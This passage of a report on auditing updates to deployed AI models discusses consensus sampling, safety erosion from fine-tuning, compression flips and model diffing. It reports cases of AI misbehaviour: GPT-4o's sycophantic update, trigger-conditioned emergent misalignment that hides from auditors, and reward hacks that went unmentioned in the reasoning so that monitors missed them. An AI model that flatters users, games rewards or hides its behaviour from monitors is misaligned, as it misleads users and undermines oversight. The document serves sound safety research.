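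This result also shows that a ratio bound limits new abilities. If the old model would solve a certain problem once in a trillion attempts, a system with R = 10 solves it at most ten times in a trillion, even if the new model solves it every time. Kalai and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that the only model to give a brilliant answer could also be the malicious one. The limit is a serious drawback for a developer whose update is supposed to add abilities.

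Some improvements fit within the bound. A company could have the audited model write ten drafts and use a new program to pick the best. No output becomes more than ten times as probable, however the program chooses, because an output can be picked only if it is among the ten drafts.

### How much two models overlap

Small differences in style can make the overlap tiny. Suppose the old model uses one of two equally good wordings 60% of the time, and the new model uses it 40% of the time. For a single choice, the overlap is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. For 100 independent choices, it is about 0.04, and it shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer. Kalai and colleagues point out that earlier experiments by Vyas and colleagues found little overlap even between models trained in the same way.

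The choices in a text are not always independent. A good model that uses one style of punctuation in the first half tends to keep using it. If the first choice determined all the others, the overlap would stay at 0.8 however long the text was.

Kalai and colleagues tested their method on images, with three sources and s = 2. Two sources produced ordinary images, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in each of its images. Choosing a source at random would deliver a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never delivered one, and with R = 4 it never abstained. This was an easy case, because both ordinary sources sampled from the same model, so their outputs overlapped completely. With only 30 prompts, the result is also consistent with a failure rate of up to 12%.

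A developer can estimate how much successive versions of a language model overlap, which the experiment does not show. For a given prompt, the developer draws answers from the old model, calculates new(y|x)/old(y|x) for each, replaces every ratio above 1 with 1, and takes the average as an estimate of Z. A light update may leave a useful overlap in short answers and very little in long ones. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the program has to count the reasoning as part of the output, because multiplying token probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, not of the answer alone. The overlap is then smaller because the text is longer.

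Narrow tasks are more promising. If two models output yes 90% and 80% of the time on a yes-or-no decision, their overlap is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues also suggest having large models write short hints for a small, trusted model that produces the final text. The answers then all come from similar distributions, but the small model may not be able to use the hints well.

The company must also keep the old model running alongside the new one, because both have to evaluate every candidate. With Z = 0.3 and R = 10, an answer takes 3.2 rounds on average.

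### Repeated queries

All these bounds apply to one prompt at a time. For a harm that a single answer can cause, the same factor also limits the average number of harmful answers over many prompts. If the old model would have given an average of 0.1 harmful answers to a million prompts, a new model within a factor c of it would give an average of at most 0.1·c to the same prompts.

A limit on each answer gives less protection against harms that build up over several answers, because the factors multiply. Suppose a user asks 100 yes-or-no questions, one about each bit of a secret key. The old model answers each at random, and the new model answers them all correctly. No answer has become more than twice as probable, yet the probability of revealing the whole key has gone from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1.

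Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that this weakness defeats near access-freeness as a protection against copying. A user can send a fixed series of prompts to a model that satisfies the definition and recover k bits of the training data with each one, until a text is complete. Consensus sampling has a similar limit. A malicious new model can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer, about 3.5 bits for R = 10, so a 256-bit key could leak in about 75 answers. An agent that produces dozens of outputs in a single run faces the same problem as the robot with its 21 steps.

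### Answering instead of abstaining

A follow-up to consensus sampling, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), removes the abstentions. Its method keeps the rejected candidates. If all R rounds fail, it ranks them by how close they came to acceptance and delivers one of the best. The risk is then at most

R·μ + (1 − Z)ᴿ·ρ,

where μ is the average risk of the safe models and ρ is the probability that this last step delivers something harmful.

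The paper treats the second term as negligible because (1 − Z)ᴿ shrinks towards zero as R grows. But with Z = 0.001 and R = 10, the term is still 0.99·ρ, and the proof does not limit ρ. The method's safety guarantee also assumes that more than half the models are safe, which is false when the only models are a safe old one and an unsafe new one.

A company with an audited model can more simply let that old model answer alone whenever consensus sampling would abstain, so every user gets an answer. This adds at most (1 − Z)ᴿ times the old model's risk, which keeps the total below R + 1 times that risk. With Z = 0.3 and R = 10, the tighter limit is 3.3 times the old risk, and the old model answers only 2.8% of prompts alone. With Z = 0.001, it writes about 99% of the answers, so users would hardly notice the update.

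## What updates have done to deployed AI models, and when rules require a new audit

OpenAI and Anthropic say they approve updates to deployed language models using benchmarks, safety evaluations, hands-on testing and trial releases to a few users. Neither mentions containment certificates. Controlled experiments and the companies' own failures show what such checks can miss.

### Ordinary training data that weakened refusals

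Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed how easily later training undoes this. They sent 330 harmful requests to each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The table gives the share of answers that received the worst grade.

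| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% → 33.9% | 0.6% → 18.8% |

Training on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The other two rows matter more for honest companies, because nobody in those experiments was trying to weaken the model.

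Training on some harmless examples weakens a model's safety more than training on others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes how He and colleagues (2024) picked benign examples that the model represents similarly to harmful ones, and found that training on them degraded safety. *Safety Offset Learning* itself uses harmless instructions, rewritten so that the model at first tends to refuse them, and pairs them with ordinary, harmless answers. It examines when training a model to comply with these requests also leads it to comply with harmful ones. A company that screened this training data for harmful answers would find none.

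The effect also occurs in models that take speech as input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three models with four benign datasets, filtered for closeness to harmful material. The share of successful attacks rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The models could still detect harmful requests internally but no longer refused them, so a probe that checks only for detection could pass a model that has stopped refusing.

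A probability ratio bound with c = 2 would have excluded these updates. On the Alpaca data, Llama's rate of the worst answers rose more than 50-fold. Repeating the old refusal tests would also have caught the change.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Repeating the old tests is less reliable when an update changes behaviour unrelated to its subject. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant writes code with security holes without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as praise for humans being enslaved by AI, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

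Control experiments suggest that the intention implied by the training examples matters. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, training on the same code did not produce the misalignment. In another experiment, the examples contained insecure code only when the prompt included a trigger phrase. The resulting model was misaligned when the phrase was present and looked normal otherwise, so an auditor who didn't know the phrase could run any number of tests without detecting the misalignment.

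The change to the weights can be tiny. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, which adds the product of one column of numbers and one row to a weight matrix. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, the adapter has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million.

It is unclear how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Severity rose with size, which accounted for a little under half of the variation (correlation 0.67). Size can't be the whole explanation, because *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice, and the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%.

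The measurements are also fragile. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage*, but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little further training repairs a misaligned model, but most of this improvement disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate shifts substantially when a different judge grades the same outputs, and that the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper therefore measures eight kinds of behaviour before and after fine-tuning and, for each harmful dataset, trains a matched control model on harmless data. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects.

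The most useful finding for an engineer is probably that, in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learned the intended task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. Stopping early requires testing versions saved during training, which customers who fine-tune through a supplier's interface often can't get. For them, the paper suggests a lower learning rate (smaller training steps), which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

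*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning can predict how well aligned its answers to them will be afterwards. An auditor might use such predictions to decide which questions to test first. But the predictions are correlations, and they don't limit how badly the updated model can behave on questions nobody chose to test.

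A model needs new tests after an attempt to repair it, because the repair may be incomplete. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), benign training after harmful training only partly restored alignment. In one example, the harmfully trained model described a skydiving scene that was not in the picture, and the repaired model gave a judgmental, stereotyped description.

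### Compressed models with the same score and different answers

Engineers compress a language model mainly by quantization, which stores its weights with fewer bits. They often compare the compressed model's accuracy on a benchmark with the original's. Suppose the original answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the compressed version gets 30 of those wrong but 30 of the other 200 right. Both models score 80% even though at least 60 answers have changed.

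*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) defines a decision flip as a case where the compressed model's top option differs from the original's. According to *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), Dutta and colleagues showed in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) that equal accuracy can hide many flips in both directions, and Proskurina and colleagues found that 4-bit compression reduces confidence most on questions where the original model's confidence was already low. Compression is therefore most likely to push behaviour outside the audited envelope in cases that were already near its edge.

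How often quantization flips a model's answers is fairly predictable on average. According to *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) found that quantization shrinks the top answer's lead roughly linearly. They used the fitted shrinkage to predict the flip rates of 16 models, with a median error of one percentage point. An engineer could use such predictions to choose between compression settings, but an average flip rate doesn't identify which answers will change.

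Counting flipped answers can miss a change in how much a model relies on its input. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026) compressed models that answer questions about pictures. Accuracy barely changed, and only 265 of 9,000 answers flipped. But the scores behind the answers could shift towards those the model gives for an averaged image with no useful detail, which meant the model was relying less on the picture.

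A tester has to know how much the unchanged model varies before attributing a difference to compression. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* measures flips after restarts and other changes that involve no quantization. It cites Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), who ran the same models on five inference engines, the programs that execute a model's calculations. The choice of engine alone changed benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points, so an audit report that names the model but not the engine leaves out part of the audited system.

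Formal comparison of a compressed network with the original could rule out flips (answers that change) across a whole region of inputs, but only for networks far smaller than language models. For a language model, testers have to run both versions on the same inputs and count the flips. There can't be more new failures on those inputs than flips, but there can be many new failures even when accuracy stays the same, because corrected errors can offset them.

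### Looking for differences inside the models

Tests only find changes that their prompts bring out. Model diffing compares the internal activity of two models instead. One common tool, the crosscoder, works in four steps:

1. Run both models on the same texts and record their activations, the numbers that their neurons produce.
2. Train a small network to rebuild both sets of activations from one shared list of features, only a few of which may be active at a time.
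3. Look for features that matter in one model and hardly at all in the other.
4. Work out what each of these responds to, then strengthen or weaken it and watch whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used crosscoders to compare two pairs of models from different developers. The features it found include one in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B linked to agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B linked to refusing requests for copyrighted text. The method's major advantage over a fixed list of evaluations is that nobody had to decide beforehand to test for either feature.

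Small updates are harder to detect inside a model. Fine-tuning mostly adjusts mechanisms the model already has, according to research reviewed in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), so there may be no new feature to find. The paper argues that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover subtle changes from narrow fine-tuning, and proposes a version built for that purpose. Rao and colleagues found that sudden shifts inside an adapter, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of emergent misalignment, did not consistently accompany misaligned behaviour.

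A list of differences between two models cannot certify an update, because nothing limits what the list leaves out. The crosscoders in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* used 100 million pairs of activations, taken from the middle layers of each model on a mix of web pages and chats. They could miss a change in another layer or one that appears only with a phrase like Betley and colleagues' trigger. The crosscoders' features also never reconstruct the activations perfectly, and the remainder could contain the change that matters. To certify the update, a researcher would have to prove that the remainder can alter the outputs by no more than a stated amount for every permitted input. Diffing can still provide a good reason to refuse an update if it finds a harmful difference that is then confirmed.

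### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the old version the next day.

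OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

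The offline evaluations looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. But no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the positive numbers. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured whether users were pleased, and flattery pleases users.

No certificate available at the time could have provided sound grounds for approving this update. A filter would have needed a program that reliably recognises flattery. A tight probability ratio bound would have limited the increase in flattering answers, including kinds that nobody had listed, but would also have blocked most of the intended changes in personality. Certifying each change separately wouldn't have been enough either. Even if each of three changes stays within a factor of 1.5 of the old model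 when trained alone, that doesn't limit how far a model trained with all three can differ from the old one.

A paired test that scored both versions' answers for sycophancy could have caught the problem. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when trial results look good.

### Anthropic's faults outside the model

An update can also change a model's outputs without changing its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025 in the systems that run its Claude models.

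The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing misrouted more of them, reaching 16% in the worst hour. Users who had reached a wrong server tended to be sent back to it, so some had a much worse experience than average.

A certificate about the weights would not have covered this. The router is ordinary code, however, with a simple requirement that short requests go to short-text servers. Engineers could prove that the router meets this requirement or have a small program check each request on arrival.

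On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty configuration that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters mid-answer. Comparing the faulty server with a reference copy of the model would have exposed this, because a token with a probability of one in a billion on the reference and one in ten on the faulty server exceeds any reasonable bound on the ratio between the two probabilities. Consensus sampling between the two would have withheld almost all such outputs.

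The third fault was a compiler bug. To choose the next token, Claude's software first picks the most probable candidates. It used a fast approximate method for this step, and the bug could make that method return completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug. Anthropic removed the workaround on 26 August 2025 because its engineers believed they had fixed the cause.

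Translation validation, which compares a compiler's output with its input, is meant to catch faults like this one. Requiring exact equality would reject an approximate method even when it works as designed, so the check needs a looser contract. For example, it could require that the most probable token is always among the candidates. Checking this at run time would take one pass through the list of probabilities.

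Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and a plan to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

These measures didn't prevent a similar episode in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding assistant to three changes in the software around the model:

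- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, to reduce delays. Users preferred the old setting, and it returned on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced code to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion happen at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

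The second change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Yet an automaton with a few states can check its requirement, which is a simple safety property: "after one deletion, no other until the user has again been away for an hour". No comparable rule exists for the third change, so its effect on code quality had to be measured. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

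### Google's training run and the silent shortcuts

In the Google case, the company analysed a small experimental training run, not part of any production model, in which the training signal had affected the model's written reasoning as well as its results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the company's approach to its newest model.

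During this run, the model used 61% fewer terms related to reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task), but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the training signal no longer had access to the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant.

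If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, then every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, would become 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have quadrupled while a monitor that counts suspicious words showed a large improvement.

Certifying the model's written reasoning would have made this worse, since the new reasoning looks cleaner than the old. The trace has to record what the model did, such as which files it changed. Blocking the model from editing its own tests would work whatever its reasoning contains, but would prevent only that one shortcut. An audit that relies on a monitor to read the model's reasoning assumes a detection rate for that monitor, and an update can invalidate that assumption. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors.

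### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

Long before language models appeared, regulators had to decide when an old approval still applies to a changed product. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a major change to the device's intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Under this rule, a maker that retrains its software every few months would have to keep making new submissions.

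Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has offered an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan together with the device, and changes that follow an authorised plan need no new submission. The FDA's guidance on AI devices, which it first finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
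- a protocol for making and testing them, with the criteria that each new version must meet
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Suppose a program finds lung tumours on scans, and the plan allows retraining on images from new scanners as long as the program still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test. A retrained version that meets this threshold can go to hospitals, but a version that also looks for heart disease falls outside the plan however well it performs.

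Like a certified weight region, the plan covers a range of changes in advance, but its evidence is usually a test on a sample, which measures average performance. For a small network, a certified weight region could serve as evidence in such a plan.

Section 515C also protects against gradual drift. A competitor can often get a device authorised by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the competitor must compare its device with the version the FDA originally authorised. This rule is similar to measuring each version of an AI system against the original instead of its predecessor.

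### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and a new one after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. Article 43 has an exception like the FDA's, under which changes to a system that keeps learning in use don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

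Under the definition, a provider cannot tell whether an unplanned change requires a new assessment until it knows whether the change affects compliance. For a language model, it can find that out only by running new tests. A containment certificate would establish whether the change affects compliance with the requirements the certificate covers.

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A company that modifies someone else's model may become the provider of a new model, with its own duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this depends on whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out how much that was, the cutoff is a third of the Act's own threshold, which is 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

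Most fine-tuning falls far below this line. Training takes roughly the same amount of computation per token, so for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the line is at about 5 trillion. A set of 6,000 examples with 500 tokens each has 3 million tokens, less than a millionth of the 5 trillion. Fine-tuning on Betley and colleagues' insecure code would fall far below the line. The guidelines use computing power to decide who has a provider's duties, so a modification below the line isn't necessarily safe.

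The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, also from July 2025, comes closer to containment. It allows a developer to do less testing on a new model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model whose risks the developer has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks and have no known difference that could be expected to increase the risk. Benchmark comparisons work better for dangerous abilities, where a lower score usually means a less capable model, than for behaviour, because emergent misalignment can appear on questions that no benchmark contains.

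### US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies. Two companies could make the same change and reach different conclusions, but outsiders can read each company's rule and hold the company to it.

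New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks. California requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 15 days, and New York requires it within 72 hours. These reports reveal a problem with an approved system only after an incident has happened.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Because the schedule is fixed, no company can avoid an audit by calling a change minor. But OpenAI's faulty update was in use for less than a week and Anthropic's faults lasted a few weeks, so a yearly audit could examine only the records of such episodes.

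### What the laboratories promise

The companies' first safety policies measured how much a model had changed by its effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 required new evaluations at every doubling. Google's first policy, from May 2024, aimed for new evaluations at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 set the threshold at a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements.

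Later versions rely more on judgement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers every new frontier model and any smaller update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability. A change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights, can also trigger a new review. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 introduced risk reports every three to six months. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think a full safety review in 2025 because of "exceptional differences" from earlier models, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. The review found that the model might have reached an early warning level for help with weapons of mass destruction.

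These triggers mostly concern new abilities. None of OpenAI's would clearly have applied to the flattering version of GPT-4o, which was no more capable of causing a catastrophe than its predecessor. OpenAI's promise to treat behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and Anthropic's evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, close part of the gap for changes in behaviour.

Names and version numbers are also a poor guide to whether a model's behaviour has changed. Google updated its open model Gemma 4 in 2026 without changing the name, according to The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs*. One variant's score on a telecoms customer-service test rose by 10.1 points. A company that had audited a product built on the old Gemma 4 could not have learned of the change from the model's name.

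### Size, purpose or behaviour

The table shows whether each kind of trigger would have required a new audit for some of the changes described above. The size rule is the EU's threshold of one third of the original computing power, applied here to any change regardless of who makes it.

| Change | Size | Purpose | Measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions | no | no | yes, if testers repeat the harmful requests |
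| Fine-tuning on insecure code | no | no | yes, if the questions go beyond code |
| 4-bit compression | no | no | yes, if testers count changed answers |
| Anthropic's routing error | no | no | yes, if tests run on the live servers |
| An unchanged chatbot starts screening job applicants | no | yes | perhaps not |

A size trigger is easy to apply because an engineer can read the amount of computing power from the records before anyone runs a test. It makes some sense for new abilities, which tend to grow with training. It fails badly for the first four changes, and lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples and the routing error involved no training.

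The last row shows why a change of purpose has to count separately. The consequences can change while the traces stay the same, as with the internal website that a company opens to the public. The EU and the FDA both treat a new purpose as a reason for a new assessment, and they are right to, however small the technical change is.

Measured behaviour is closest to what an auditor cares about, but someone has to choose the right measurement. OpenAI had many evaluations but lacked the one it needed. Setting the threshold is also difficult. If the engine alone can move a benchmark score by 16.6 points, requiring an audit after every one-point change would cause constant false alarms, while ignoring changes below 17 points would miss the 3% drop in Claude Code. The new version may also recognise the tests.

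Regulators could reduce the cost of auditing by using cheap tests to flag updates that may need a new audit. These tests compare two models' outputs and can run after every update, including changes to the engine, the prompt and the router. If the difference exceeded normal variation, the developer would need either a certificate that covers the affected requirements or a new audit of them. A developer that had planned the change in advance could point to its plan. The tests would still miss rare and hidden changes, so the gravest harms also need a check that updates must pass before release.
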